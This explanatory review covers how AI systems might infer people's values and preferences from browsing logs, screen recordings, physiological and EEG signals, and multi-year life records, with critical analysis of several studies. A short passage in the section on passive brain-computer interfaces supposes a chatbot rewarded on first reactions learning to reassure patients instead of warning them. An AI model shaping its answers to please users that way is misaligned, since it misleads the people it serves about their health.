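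Some of the sites and apps that the models relied on are easy to connect to the traits they predicted. A Bible app pointed to a high purity score, and a site that raises money for animal rescue pointed to a high care score. Other links are harder to explain, such as those between a solitaire game and respect for authority, or between a pizza chain's app and less concern about suffering. One of the strongest markers of high income was adadvisor.net, an advertising tracker that browsers contact without the user choosing to visit it.

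Some of the markers may reflect age more than values. Snapchat counted towards openness to change, and aarp.org, the site of an American organisation for older people, counted towards valuing security. A model could do fairly well by estimating somebody's age and predicting the values common at that age. The published results compare desktop, phone and app data, but they don't show how well age alone would predict values.

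More data of the same kind may not help much, because among heavy users, accuracy changed little once the model had about 40 of a person's sites. Kalimeri and colleagues still expect longer observation and fuller data, such as complete web addresses, to improve the predictions. They describe the sample as close to the American population, though people aged 18 to 24 made up only 3.4% of it, compared with 13% in the census.

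Having people's words does not guarantee better predictions. Kalimeri and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Chen and others that predicted people's values from their social media posts, with AUCs of 0.56 to 0.61. Its methods were much cruder than today's language models, so it is weak evidence about what those models could do with the same posts.

### Turning a log into statements

A random forest takes in a website as a column of numbers, but a language model can read the page itself. The general user models described earlier depend on this ability. Shaikh and colleagues build theirs in three stages. The first proposes statements about the user from each new screenshot or email, the second searches the existing statements for related ones, and the third revises the old statements in light of the new ones.

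For example, the program first generated the statement that the user periodically looked at ice cream recipes while writing, with a confidence of 6 out of 10. After recording that the user had sent such recipes to a colleague during a meeting, it merged the two into the statement that the user was regularly distracted by ice cream recipes and raised the confidence to 10. Each statement also has a rate of decay, so "is eating ice cream" fades sooner than "is a PhD student".

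The email test also gave participants statements from two simpler versions of the system, one that could not search and one that could neither search nor revise. Their statements were 73% and 74% accurate, close to the full system's 76%, but participants preferred the full system's statements in about 62% of comparisons.

Searching also improved the confidence scores. Shaikh and colleagues measured them with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the truth (1 if the statement was true, 0 if not), so lower is better. The full system scored 0.17, and the version without search scored 0.36. But a program that gave every statement a confidence of 0.76 would have scored about 0.18. In the five-day screen test, 79% of statements were accurate and the Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.17 that a constant confidence of 0.79 would have scored. Most of the error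 came from giving true statements low confidence. Shaikh and colleagues prefer this kind of error because an overconfident assistant would act on things it had got wrong.

Vague statements are also easier to get right. One participant marked as correct a statement that they were aware of the risks of investing, including the possible loss of money, which is true of most adults. Psychologists have long known that people accept general descriptions as personal ones (the Barnum effect), and one participant recommended the system as a replacement for zodiac signs. A useful check would be to give people statements written about somebody else and count how many they accept.

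Other statements were specific, including one that a participant was unhappy with their job. In a few, the program inferred values directly from behaviour. For example, one participant's emails showed occasional food delivery orders, and the program concluded that they valued convenience and would pay for it, although someone who ordered because their oven was broken would have received the same emails.

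### Forecasting the next action

Predictions of a person's next action can be checked more objectively, because the researcher can wait and see what the person does. Shaikh and colleagues' prediction program, LongNAP, writes a note on what the user seems to be doing, uses it to search its earlier notes, and revises its reasoning based on what it finds. A second language model scores each prediction from 0 to 1 by how closely it resembles what happened, and LongNAP saves the notes that led to good predictions.

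The 17.1% of forecasts that count as well aligned scored at least 0.5. The team also scored sample sequences on this scale. In one, the user switched back and forth between a cricket video and charts from a machine-learning experiment. A sequence in which the user watched cricket and then looked at the charts, but ended by reading comments under a video, scored 0.52. One in which the user stayed with cricket almost throughout scored 0.15. A score just over 0.5 therefore means that the forecast got the general course of the session right but several steps wrong.

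Of LongNAP's high-confidence forecasts, 26% passed. When trained on one user, it scored 39% higher than the best method that only prompted a language model. It scored 13% higher than the best alternative when it trained on several people and forecast for new ones, so personal history evidently helps.

A screen recording could also test a personal model without a questionnaire. The tester would hold back a session, show the model ten posts from it and ask which ones the person opened. With a technical article, the model would predict which sections the person read and which terms they looked up. Both depend on tastes and knowledge that people seldom write down. This test is still a proposal and has produced no scores.

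Such a test can take account of the posts a person ignored, but accuracy can then be misleading. If Nora opens one post in twenty, a model that always predicts "no" is right 95% of the time without using any information about her. AUC avoids this problem because a model that gives every post the same score gets 0.5, the same as chance. The tester should also hold back whole later sessions instead of scattered frames, because two frames a second apart are nearly identical. Even a model with a perfect score would predict only which posts Nora opens, which may differ from the ones she would be glad to have opened.

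### Finding one preference among many clicks

A person who asks an assistant to "find me a book in the genre I usually enjoy" expects it to work out the genre from past behaviour. *PERSONATRAIL* (Yang, Ki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether assistants can do this, using a benchmark of 2,524 requests. Some depend on a preference like this one, and others refer to a page the user visited, such as a recipe they looked at last Tuesday.

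The 200 users are synthetic. A language model turned short character sketches into profiles with an age, a job and hobbies, then chose websites to suit them. For each site, the program set a preference, such as mystery novels, and had an AI agent look for five to eight different items that matched it. The agent clicked through the live website, using its categories and filters. The program recorded every click, then added made-up timestamps 3 to 15 seconds apart.

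Because the program fixed each preference in advance, Yang and colleagues could check whether a method recovered it. They first tried the simplest method, picking the item that occurs most often in the history. This found the right preference 6.9% of the time for requests involving one website and 13.2% of the time for requests spanning several. The most repeated clicks in a history are on search buttons, menus and cookie banners.

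When the researchers gave the counting method only the relevant sessions, it was right 41.4% of the time on one website and 39.9% across several. When they also specified the type of preference to look for, such as a genre, accuracy rose to 86.0% and 77.6%. So counting works well once somebody has decided which clicks express a taste and which taste the request is about. A language model that had to make those decisions itself from the full history reached 61.9% and 67.0%, though the same model had generated the data, which may have made the task easier.

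Acting on a preference is harder still. Without history, the agents completed at most 2% of the preference requests. With the team's memory system, they completed 22% to 63% of the preference requests involving one website, depending on the language model, and at most 26% of those involving several. The agents ran on fairly small or inexpensive models, so stronger models may do better.

Yang and colleagues compared the synthetic histories with 443,652 sessions from real online shoppers. After they removed single-click visits from the real data, the typical session had nine events in the synthetic histories and eight in the real ones. In both, about seven sessions in ten returned to a page already seen. The synthetic sessions are therefore realistic in length and in how often they return to a page, but the preferences behind them are much simpler than a real person's, because each synthetic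 user has one fixed preference of each type. A real person might read mysteries on trains and history at home, and lose interest in both after a bad week at work.

### Clicks, questionnaires and values

These studies predict different things. LongNAP forecasts behaviour in the next few minutes, which a model can get right from routine alone. If Nora opens the video app at 11 p.m. on most nights, her history is enough to predict that she will open it tonight, even if it doesn't show why she does.

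A questionnaire score is more general, since it summarises how somebody describes themselves across many situations, but it is also very coarse. Suppose a model correctly places Nora in the upper half for both benevolence and achievement. Many other people belong there too, and knowing this about her isn't enough to tell whether she would skip a training run to help a friend move house.

Traits could still be useful if they helped a system guess preferences that a person had never expressed. *PACIFIC* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) tested this by having a language model choose among four answers to a question about a user. With no information about the user, the model picked the right answer about 26% of the time. When it was given five stated preferences from unrelated areas, it was right 29% of the time if they reflected a mixture of personality traits, and 63% of the time if they all reflected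 the trait behind the right answer.

A language model wrote the preferences to express particular traits, so the researchers had built much of the connection between traits and preferences into the data. Real people's histories also have no trait labels. When Zhao and colleagues removed the labels and had a program search for the relevant preferences, accuracy was 43%. The experiment therefore suggests that if someone's tastes follow their personality closely, a system that can recognise the personality will guess new tastes better.

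Knowing what Nora values would mean knowing what she would give up for her friends, which of her late nights she considers mistakes, and what she would want in situations her history doesn't cover. A system could accurately predict her clicks and her score on every questionnaire without being able to infer these things.

### What the log leaves out

A browsing history contains only responses to what was on offer. If a recommendation algorithm has never shown Nora a pottery class, the absence of pottery from her history is no evidence that she would dislike it. If it has shown her videos about running every day for a year, her many visits to them partly reflect those recommendations.

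Much of what people care about happens away from the screen. Participants in Shaikh and colleagues' screen study pointed out that the system missed what they did on their phones, and some in the email study said their inbox did not represent their lives. In those cases, the program had based its description of them on whatever the inbox contained, such as financial decisions or a recent purchase. Nora's breakfast with a friend might leave a single message saying "9 at the usual place?", while ordering a phone charger leaves a dozen page visits and four emails.

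Even when the log seems to show a consequence, the person may not have acted; someone can read three pages about a hotel, for example, and never go. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot's answer, then asks again when it detects a related page or email. In a two-week trial with eight people, most of the changes in trust were downward, which is weak evidence that first reactions and considered judgments differ. The researchers point out that the later page or email does not establish that the person followed the advice.

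Logs also contain things that other people put there. One participant in the email study had received a phishing message, and the general user model treated its subject as the participant's interest, with fairly high confidence. On a shared tablet, a child's cartoons and a grandparent's crossword go into the same history. App records can also mislead. In the study by Kalimeri and colleagues, an app counted as in use whenever it was open on the screen, even if nobody was using it.

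People often search on someone else's behalf. If Nora spends an evening reading about hip replacements because her father needs one, a system could wrongly infer that she has a bad hip. Her reading is good evidence that she cares about her father, but drawing that conclusion requires information about whom the search was for, which a list of web addresses rarely contains.

People can also read a site out of duty, or to keep up with people they disagree with. Kalimeri and colleagues' models used Fox News as one of the markers of people whose morality centres on loyalty, authority and purity. This works on average because more of a site's regular visitors share its outlook than oppose it. But a journalist who covers the channel, or someone who watches it to prepare for arguments with a relative, may visit more often than a viewer who agrees with it, and the model would then assign a higher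 probability to the wrong answer.

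## What bodily signals reveal

A journalist who covers a news channel and a viewer who loves it can have the same browsing history. If both wore sensors while watching, the recordings might show that one was bored and the other delighted. How much an AI system could rely on that difference depends on which part of a feeling the sensors measure.

Psychologists commonly describe feelings by their arousal, which ranges from drowsy to frantic, and their valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant they are. Most feelings also have an object, which is what they are about. Someone opening a letter from a hospital and someone watching a horror film may both be highly aroused and uncomfortable, but the first is afraid for her own health and the second for a character. An assistant that measured only arousal and valence might offer to stop the film, even though the viewer wants to be frightened.

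### What each signal measures

The autonomic nervous system controls the heart, sweat glands and pupils without conscious effort. *The psychophysiology of guilt in healthy adults* describes a sympathetic branch that readies the body for action and a parasympathetic branch that conserves energy. Both are always active, and emotions often involve changes in both at once.

| Signal | What it measures | How quickly it responds | What it mostly reflects |
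|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | Beats per minute | Within a few beats | Exertion, arousal and some valence |
| Heart rate variability | Differences in the time between beats | Usually needs a minute or more of recording | Calm versus strain |
| Skin conductance | Sweating, usually on the hand | A few seconds | Arousal |
| Pupil size | Width of the pupil | About a second | Light, arousal and mental effort |
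| Facial muscle activity | Electrical activity in muscles that frown or smile | Under a second | Valence |
| EEG | Electrical activity at the scalp | Thousandths of a second | Attention, workload, surprise and seeing errors |
| fMRI | Changes in blood flow in the brain | Several seconds | Which regions are active, including some that respond to reward |

*Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions*, a meta-analysis, likewise associates facial muscles and heart rate with valence, and skin conductance and pupil size with arousal. Researchers mostly established these links in people sitting still in a laboratory. At home, climbing stairs also speeds up the heart, a warm room makes the hands sweat, and a bright screen shrinks the pupils.

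Readings from the heart, skin, pupils and face provide almost no information about what a feeling is about. Matching them to a log of events can show what the person was reacting to, but only when the events are far apart in time. If Nora flicks to a new clip every two seconds, a rise in her skin conductance could be a response to any of the last few clips.

EEG is fast enough to separate the clips, but the skull blurs the activity of many brain cells together. fMRI locates activity much more precisely, to about 1 millimetre according to *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* (2023), though the person has to lie in a scanner. Researchers have used fMRI to reconstruct some of what people were seeing or hearing. But a person's feeling may not be about what they are looking at. Nora could be watching a video of a cat while worrying about her father's hip operation.

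### From a signal back to a feeling

Experiments usually induce a feeling and measure the resulting signal. For example, a researcher might show people a funny film and record the activity of their smile muscles. An assistant has to infer the feeling from the signal, which neuroscientists call reverse inference. This is risky because most signals have several causes. The amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain, is involved in fear, but *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses* points out that its activity is neither sufficient nor necessary for feeling afraid.

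The risk also depends on how common the feeling is. Imagine a detector that fires in 80% of the moments Nora enjoys and in 30% of all other moments, and suppose she enjoys 10% of her moments online (all invented figures). Bayes' rule gives the chance that a firing means enjoyment:

P(enjoyment | firing) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.23

In 1,000 moments, the detector fires in 80 of the 100 she enjoys and in 270 of the 900 she doesn't. Only 80 of the 350 firings, or about 23%, are correct. The detector is much more reliable when it doesn't fire, because she enjoys only 20 of those 650 moments, or about 3%.

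Making the detector more sensitive would hardly help. Even if it caught every enjoyable moment, only 27% of the moments it flagged would be enjoyable. Cutting the false alarm rate from 30% to 9% would raise that figure to about 50%.

Other evidence can also help by narrowing down which moments to consider. Suppose Nora enjoys half of the clips she chooses to replay. When the detector fires during one of these clips, the chance that she is enjoying it is 73%, much higher than the chance based on the detector alone.

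### Whether emotions have bodily signatures

Reverse inference would be much easier if every emotion produced its own pattern across the body. *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) combined 202 studies to look for such patterns. The researchers in those studies induced emotions in healthy adults, for example by showing them films or asking them to imagine a scene, and measured changes in responses such as heart rate, blood pressure and sweating. The analysis covered anger, fear, disgust, happiness, sadness and neutral states.

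Emotions clearly affected the body, with average increases in 59.4% of the measures across the emotions. But the pattern of increases did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another. Results for the same emotion also varied widely. For 54% of the effects, differences beyond chance accounted for a moderate to substantial share of the variation between results. The method used to induce the emotion explained little of this variation. The effects shrank when the team corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive findings.

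Lisa Feldman Barrett, one of the study's two senior authors, argues that an emotion such as anger is a population of varied episodes with no bodily pattern common to all of them. The body prepares for whatever the person is about to do. Shouting, crying, freezing and smiling in anger place different demands on the heart, so the body's response should differ too. Barrett adds in *Variation is the norm* that this variation does not make emotions illusory or random.

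The meta-analysis fits her theory but does not fully test it. The original studies seldom recorded details of the situation, so Siegel and colleagues could not check whether the variation depended on what people were preparing to do. The variation might instead come from causes unrelated to emotion.

Other researchers argue that emotions have distinct bodily signatures. The review *Feelings and the body* concluded that the research, on the whole, supported this view. According to *Towards PPG-based anger detection for emotion regulation*, Sylvia Kreibig's review of 134 studies found that anger typically raises heart rate and lowers its variability. However, a signature has to be specific as well as consistent. Fear also activates the sympathetic nervous system, so a fast heartbeat is poor evidence of whether a person is angry or afraid.

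Robert Levenson has suggested that emotions in the laboratory are often too weak to produce the bodily signatures that would appear in real life. Looking at a photograph of a snake, for example, is less frightening than stepping on one. In *Reply to Barrett* (2016), Ralph Adolphs agrees that words such as "anger" and "fear" may need revising, but argues that a science of emotion needs objective criteria for its categories.

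Another possibility is that the signatures are brief and averaging over a whole film hides them. In *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* (2022), Pasquini, Noohi and colleagues showed 45 healthy older adults five clips of about 90 seconds, chosen to evoke awe, sadness, amusement, disgust and nurturant love. They recorded eight bodily signals second by second. A program that grouped similar moments found five recurring bodily states, each typically lasting several seconds, that differed between the clips.

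With only one clip per emotion, the bodily states might be responses to the particular clips rather than to the emotions. The disgust clip showed someone removing wax from an ear, and the awe clip showed landscapes. Showing the same people a second disgusting film, perhaps about rotten food, would help distinguish between the two explanations. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* describes a related problem: researchers tend to choose stimuli that separate the emotions as cleanly as possible, then treat a program's success at telling them apart as evidence of a biological signature.

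On balance, the evidence is against a universal match between bodily signals and emotions that a wristband could use to read anyone's feelings. One person's body may still respond consistently to recurring situations, and a model could learn these patterns from that person's labelled recordings. It is also easier to infer whether an emotion is positive or negative than to identify the specific emotion. *Reliability of Physiological Responses Induced by Basic Emotions* notes that autonomic responses distinguish positive from negative emotions more consistently than they distinguish one specific emotion from another.

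### Forecasting choices from brain activity

Researchers can also use brain activity to predict what people will do without first identifying their emotions. In *When Brain Beats Behavior*, Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017) scanned 30 people while they decided whether to fund real projects from a crowdfunding website. They could predict each person's decisions from activity in the nucleus accumbens, which responds to the prospect of reward, and the medial prefrontal cortex, which helps weigh options. Only activity in the nucleus accumbens also forecast which projects would raise enough money online weeks later.

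*Brain Activity Foreshadows Stock Price Dynamics* reports two experiments on share prices. Average activity in the anterior insula, a region associated with anxious arousal and avoiding risk, forecast whether a price would change direction the next day. This held in two stock markets, although the participants' own choices did not forecast the prices.

According to the researchers, a person's brain activity could forecast a market better than the choice it leads to because a choice combines an early emotional reaction, which people largely share, with later considerations that are more personal. Someone might feel excited about a folding bicycle but decide against it because she lives on a steep hill. Other people are likely to share her excitement but not her reason for deciding against it, so her excitement is a better guide than her decision to how the bicycle will sell.

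*Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice* found that forecasts from behaviour improved when the laboratory participants were demographically similar to the internet users, while forecasts from brain activity remained significant even as the similarity weakened.

An assistant serving one person needs to know about the hill. The component that forecasts markets well is the one Nora shares with strangers, so a system that relied on it would recommend the bicycle to her. The studies do show that brain activity can contain information missing from people's choices. But the studies used it to forecast pledges of money or price movements, and people can regret what they pledge.

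### Brain signals as a reward for machines

Someone normally has to write a reward function or rate a machine's behaviour to produce one. *WBE and DRL* suggests using brain activity itself as the reward, especially for reactions that are hard to label, such as a sense of fairness. The most developed version uses error potentials, changes in the EEG when someone sees a mistake, including one made by a machine. The main advantage, according to *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025), is that the response is involuntary, so people can evaluate a robot without stopping to grade it.

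A typical system works as follows:

1. A person wearing an EEG cap watches a machine make some correct moves and some wrong ones.
2. A program learns to distinguish the brain activity that follows each kind.
3. The machine begins its real task, and after each action the program estimates the probability *p* that the person saw a mistake.
4. The system converts *p* into a reward. With the simple rule *r* = 1 − 2*p*, an action that is certainly right scores 1 and one that is certainly wrong scores −1.
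5. A reinforcement learning algorithm makes the actions with higher rewards more likely.

Many earlier systems reduced the signal to a yes or no. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025), this discards information about how confident the program is, and many systems are impractical on a large scale because they need recalibrating for each user.

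Single readings are not very accurate. In *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* (2026), Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues had two men watch a cursor jump around a grid and silently judge whether each jump brought it acceptably closer to a target. Programs calibrated to each man's EEG distinguished good jumps from bad ones with 67.4% accuracy for one man and 64.1% for the other. Anything above 56.2% was better than chance.

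A machine can learn from a signal this weak if it sees the same kind of action often enough. If each reading is right 65% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority vote of 25 readings is right about 94% of the time. But repetition can't remove a consistent error. The brain response is stronger the more an event differs from what the person expected, so a good move that the person had not thought of might look like a mistake. A robot trained on such a signal could learn to avoid good moves that surprise its user.

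### Steering generative models

The newest experiments apply the idea to generative AI. *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) aims to help people who cannot easily speak or type, such as those with the paralysing disease ALS. The researchers recorded EEG from ten healthy volunteers, who each judged 130 computer-generated images as satisfying or unsatisfying. Their best program, first trained on large collections of other EEG recordings, predicted these judgements with 80.68% accuracy on a balanced set.

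The team then put the program in a loop. An image model draws a picture, the person looks at it, and the program estimates from the EEG whether they are satisfied. If not, a language model compares the picture with the original request and rewrites the prompt, and the image model draws a new picture. The models' parameters do not change during this process.

With GPT-4o's image generator, the share of satisfying images rose from about 65% for first drafts to 92% after the loop. With the older Stable Diffusion XL, it rose from 3% to 28%. Much of that gain may have come from rewriting the prompts, since the EEG only indicated whether an image was satisfying, and the language model identified what was wrong. Rewriting every prompt several times without any brain signal would probably improve the pictures too.

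Base rates also matter here. Suppose the program is right 80% of the time about both satisfying and unsatisfying images. The person would be satisfied with about 88% of the first drafts it accepted from GPT-4o, but only 12% of those it accepted from Stable Diffusion XL, because so few of that model's first drafts are satisfying.

The accuracy figure also comes from favourable conditions. The team discarded trials in which a volunteer judged a picture differently on a second look, although people are often undecided about a picture. The program analysed the two seconds ending just before the volunteer pressed a button, so it would have no marker for which two seconds to analyse in someone who cannot press one.

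Mihić Zidar and colleagues tested whether the agreement detector would transfer from the cursor task to a conversation. The same two men then talked with an AI agent that completed sentences in more or less expected ways, such as "While eating the soup, Ariel could taste the mold." If the detector had transferred, its output should have shifted at the odd words. It fluctuated throughout the conversation with no clear response to them, and the team did not take the statistical analysis further.

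A detector of mental workload did better. Two other men calibrated it by alternating between subtraction and rest, then took part in a spelling contest whose words grew harder over ten rounds. Estimated workload rose clearly for one man. For the other, the rise was not statistically significant and reversed in the last rounds, possibly because he had given up. The hardest words came last, so tiredness could explain part of the rise. The study was a small pilot, and each detector had been calibrated on the person who then used it, so the results don't show whether the detectors would work on new people.

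The agreement detector failed partly because it is hard to tell what a listener is reacting to. In the cursor task, the researchers knew exactly when each jump happened and could look at the brain activity that followed. A conversation has no such markers, and a listener may react to a word, a tone of voice or something they have just remembered. An unexpected word is also not necessarily unwelcome, since people enjoy jokes because of words they did not expect.

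### The case for passive brain-computer interfaces

Thorsten Zander, whose research group ran the conversation study, coined the term "passive brain-computer interface" for a device that estimates a person's mental state without any effort on their part. It is not meant to read thoughts or an inner monologue. In *Teaching AI empathy using brain signals*, a Foresight Institute podcast episode, he argues that such devices may offer the most concrete path to solving the alignment problem. He co-founded Zander Labs, so he has a commercial stake in the idea.

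He bases his case on how little information people now give AI systems. A user may talk to a chatbot for ten minutes and leave a single thumbs-up, usually without indicating which sentence helped. Continuous EEG might show that they struggled with the second paragraph and were startled by the fourth. This would take no extra work from the user, and someone too polite to complain might still show a reaction.

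Information theory gives a rough idea of the potential. An error-free yes-or-no answer carries 1 bit if both answers are equally likely. A reading that is right with probability *a* carries

1 + *a* log₂ *a* + (1 − *a*) log₂(1 − *a*) bits

A yes-or-no reading that is 65% accurate carries about 0.07 bits of information, so roughly 15 independent readings carry as much as one button press. A cap that took a usable reading every second would collect that much in 15 seconds, and over a long conversation it could collect far more than any user would be willing to type. This supports Zander's argument, provided that the system can identify which moments to read and that its errors are independent. His group's pilot suggests that finding those moments is a serious obstacle.

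Additional readings would also mostly capture first reactions. A patient may recoil when a chatbot tells him that his symptoms need urgent attention, and be grateful an hour later that it did. A chatbot rewarded for avoiding that recoil would learn to reassure patients instead of warning them. Advertisers could also use the signals that help an assistant detect confusion to find out when a user is easiest to persuade. Zander himself warns that social networks could exploit unconscious brain reactions to manipulate people, and he doubts that regulation alone would prevent it.

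### A racing heart before a speech

Nora is giving a speech at a friend's wedding. Ten minutes before it, her heart rate is 120 beats a minute, her hands are sweating and she is frowning. She dreads standing up, but she asked to give the speech, has spent three weekends writing it and would be hurt if someone else took her place.

Omar is also about to give a speech at the wedding, and his readings are identical to Nora's. He agreed only because the groom's mother insisted, he thinks wedding speeches are a waste of an evening, and he would be delighted if something stopped him from speaking. A good assistant would help Nora give her speech and help Omar get out of his gracefully.

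Better sensors would not distinguish the two people. A perfect detector of arousal and valence would show that both are very agitated and feel terrible. If it could also identify what the feeling is about, it would show that both are afraid of speaking in front of 90 guests. They differ in how the speech fits into the rest of their lives, which is not part of what either feels at the moment. Recordings made afterwards might not help either, because both may feel relieved when the speech is over.

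Bodily signals are more useful for questions about how someone feels in the moment. A recording of Nora's smile muscles during her late night on the video app could help an assistant distinguish the clips she enjoyed from those she merely kept watching, but it wouldn't show whether half an hour of laughter was worth being tired at breakfast.

The most useful evidence about the speech is a message she had sent the bride a week earlier: "Don't let me back out, however much I beg."

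## What a record of many years adds

Nora sent that message to the bride a week before the wedding, so an assistant that had recorded only the wedding day would not have it. An assistant with ten years of her records might also find that she had tried to back out of three earlier speeches and was proud of all three afterwards.

For *Can ChatGPT Learn My Life From a Week of First-Person Video?*, Harris (2025) recorded 54 hours of video in a week with a camera worn on his head. One model described a frame from every 30 seconds, and Harris trained GPT-4o further on summaries of the descriptions. After training on three days of summaries, GPT-4o answered 4 of 13 questions about him correctly. After the full week, it answered 7 correctly, including his home city and favourite sport, while a smaller model went from 3 correct answers to 2. Although no summary mentioned a nut allergy, GPT-4o also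 described him as having one, perhaps because he had eaten several sandwiches made with sunflower-seed spread.

Thirteen questions are too few to measure how quickly either model learned. Most of them also asked about stable facts, such as his height and his car, which a longer record would mainly confirm.

### What takes years to appear

Some behaviour only makes sense once the plan behind it is carried out. Suppose a man saves a third of his salary for six years and never goes on holiday. A model with one month of his purchases might conclude that he dislikes spending money. In the seventh year he opens a restaurant, which suggests that he was saving for something he badly wanted. Even a long record misses plans that are never carried out, though. If he had fallen ill in the fifth year and never opened the restaurant, his purchases would still have suggested that he disliked spending money.

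A longer record also makes it easier to tell habits from exceptions. Nora runs on Tuesday evenings, so a one-week log contains one run, while a ten-year log covers about 520 Tuesdays. Suppose she missed 60 of those runs, 45 of them because a friend needed her. Most of the 460 runs she completed add little new information, but the missed ones are evidence of what she puts ahead of running.

Few weeks include a serious illness, a death in the family or a new job, and researchers need data from before such events to see how people react to them. *Reexamining Adaptation and the Set Point Model of Happiness* (Lucas, Clark and colleagues, 2003) examined marriage using a long-running survey that asked the same people every year how satisfied they were with their lives. On average, people who married became more satisfied and then drifted back towards their earlier level. But reactions varied widely,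 with some people staying far above their earlier level for years and others becoming less satisfied. A model based only on the average would predict that marriage makes little lasting difference to a person's satisfaction, when that person could end up much more satisfied or less satisfied than before.

To detect a change of mind, an observer needs records from before and after it, and enough of them to rule out a passing mood. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that hunger, arousal and scarcity temporarily shift what people want. If a vegetarian eats a burger at 1 a.m., they may just be hungry, but if they have bought mince every week for two years, they have probably stopped being a vegetarian.

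Choosing can also change what a person prefers. Kanwal and Tran cite studies in which people came to think more highly of the option they had chosen and less highly of the one they had rejected, mostly when they had been unsure before choosing. If Nora only slightly preferred Leeds to York when she chose it, five contented years there would make her original preference look much stronger than it was.

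### Following one person and sampling many

On a fixed budget, following people for years means studying fewer of them, but it shows which ones changed their minds. In an invented example, a researcher asks 1,000 people in 2016 whether they put career or family first, and asks a different 1,000 in 2026. Both times, 500 say career. This could mean that nobody changed their mind, or that everybody did and the two groups swapped places. If she had gone back to the same 1,000 people, she might have found that 400 still said career, 400 still said family and 100 had moved in each direction.

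Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that people care more about meaningful relationships as they get older, and that conditions early in life shape the values of a whole generation. If 70-year-olds value family more than 20-year-olds do, either process could be responsible, and comparing the two age groups does not show which.

One person's record can be ambiguous because she ages as the world around her changes. If Nora stopped going out in 2020, she might have grown tired of parties, or she might have been following pandemic rules. Other people's records from the same years would help distinguish these explanations. They would also provide more examples of events that Nora has been through only once, so a model of one person still benefits from other people's data.

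### How well long records predict lives

The Future of Families and Child Wellbeing Study has followed thousands of American families with children born around 2000. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe a contest that used the study's data, the Fragile Families Challenge. They gave 160 teams data from the child's birth to age nine and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15. These were the child's school grades and perseverance, the household's material hardship and eviction, and whether the child's main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training.

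To predict grades, the teams had 12,942 pieces of information about each child and the later grades of 2,121 children to learn from. The organisers scored predictions for other children using a version of R², where 0 is no better than predicting the average for everybody and 1 is perfect. The best predictions scored 0.19, which means their typical error (root mean squared error) was only about 10% smaller than the error from guessing the average.

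Across the six outcomes, the best models did only slightly better than a simple benchmark. The size of the error depended strongly on which family a team was predicting and only weakly on the technique it used. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that the scores for different outcomes are hard to compare, partly because some outcomes are much rarer than others. For example, only 6% of the families in the training data had experienced eviction.

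Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, went back to 40 of the families to find out why the predictions of grades had failed. They deliberately included many children whose grades were far above or below the best model's prediction, and the main interviewer for each family knew neither the prediction nor the result. They divide the expected error into two parts:

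expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

People with identical records can have different outcomes, and this causes irreducible error. Learning error occurs when the model's estimate of the average outcome for those people is wrong. A better algorithm can reduce learning error, but reducing irreducible error requires a different prediction task, such as one with more information about each person.

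The interviews revealed several causes of irreducible error. One was that some events happened after the record stopped. Bella had a happy childhood, but later her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed and Bella began to struggle at school. Charles, who attended school online, spent one term working in the basement, where he often played video games. His grade average that term was 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, but the model had predicted 3.15. His mother ended the basement sessions and his grades recovered.

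In other cases, the survey had missed something or measured it crudely. Lola's average was 3.75, against a prediction of 3.04. When she was small and her mother was in trouble, an elderly neighbour got her ready for school every morning, which no survey question covered. Hennessey's average was 1.25, against a prediction of 2.71. She had chosen the lowest available answer, "not very close", to describe her relationship with her mother, but they fought physically and her mother sometimes threw her out.

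A continuous behavioural log might have recorded the neighbour and the fights. But richer records make it harder for a model to learn. Even if all 12,942 items had been yes-or-no questions, there would be 2 to the power of 12,942 possible combinations of answers, far more than the people who have ever lived. As each person's record grows, a model therefore needs data from many more people. A log kept only up to the age of nine also could not have contained the death of Bella's father. The interviews can't establish how much each cause contributed to the total error, because families were explaining the past with hindsight.

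*Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023) drew on records of far more people. Its model, life2vec, used Danish registers of work, income, residence and hospital contacts from 2008 to 2015. The team turned each entry into a short artificial sentence and each life into a sequence of these sentences. They first trained the model to fill in missing words and recognise the right order of events, much as developers train language models on text, and then trained it to make particular predictions.

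One task was to predict which adults aged 55 or younger would die in the four years after the records ended. The team used data on about 2.3 million people. The model scored 0.41, 11% better than the best alternative, on a corrected form of the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. As a rough guide, a score of 0.41 would mean about 70% of predictions were correct in a group with equal numbers of deaths and survivals and equal error rates for both. Of five people who died although the model had placed them in a low-risk region, two died in accidents.

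The number of events in a person's record made no significant difference to the accuracy of death predictions, though more health events helped. This is weak evidence about long records, because no record covered more than eight years and a busy year can contain more events than three quiet ones. The result also doesn't contradict the Fragile Families Challenge, which predicted school grades rather than death and scored its predictions differently.

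A newer study, *Large language models predict cognition and education*, used essays by people born in Britain in 1958. According to its full title, the predictions were close to or better than those from genetic data or expert assessment. This suggests that a small amount of well-chosen material can be very informative, though the study's own caveat is that prediction alone does not identify what links the essays to the outcomes.

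None of these results measures how well a model can infer preferences. Bella did not want her father to die or her grades to fall, and the people whose deaths life2vec correctly predicts usually want to live. A model could predict every layoff in Denmark without providing any information about whether people had liked their jobs. Conversely, a friend may know exactly what Nora wants from the next ten years without knowing whether she will get it.

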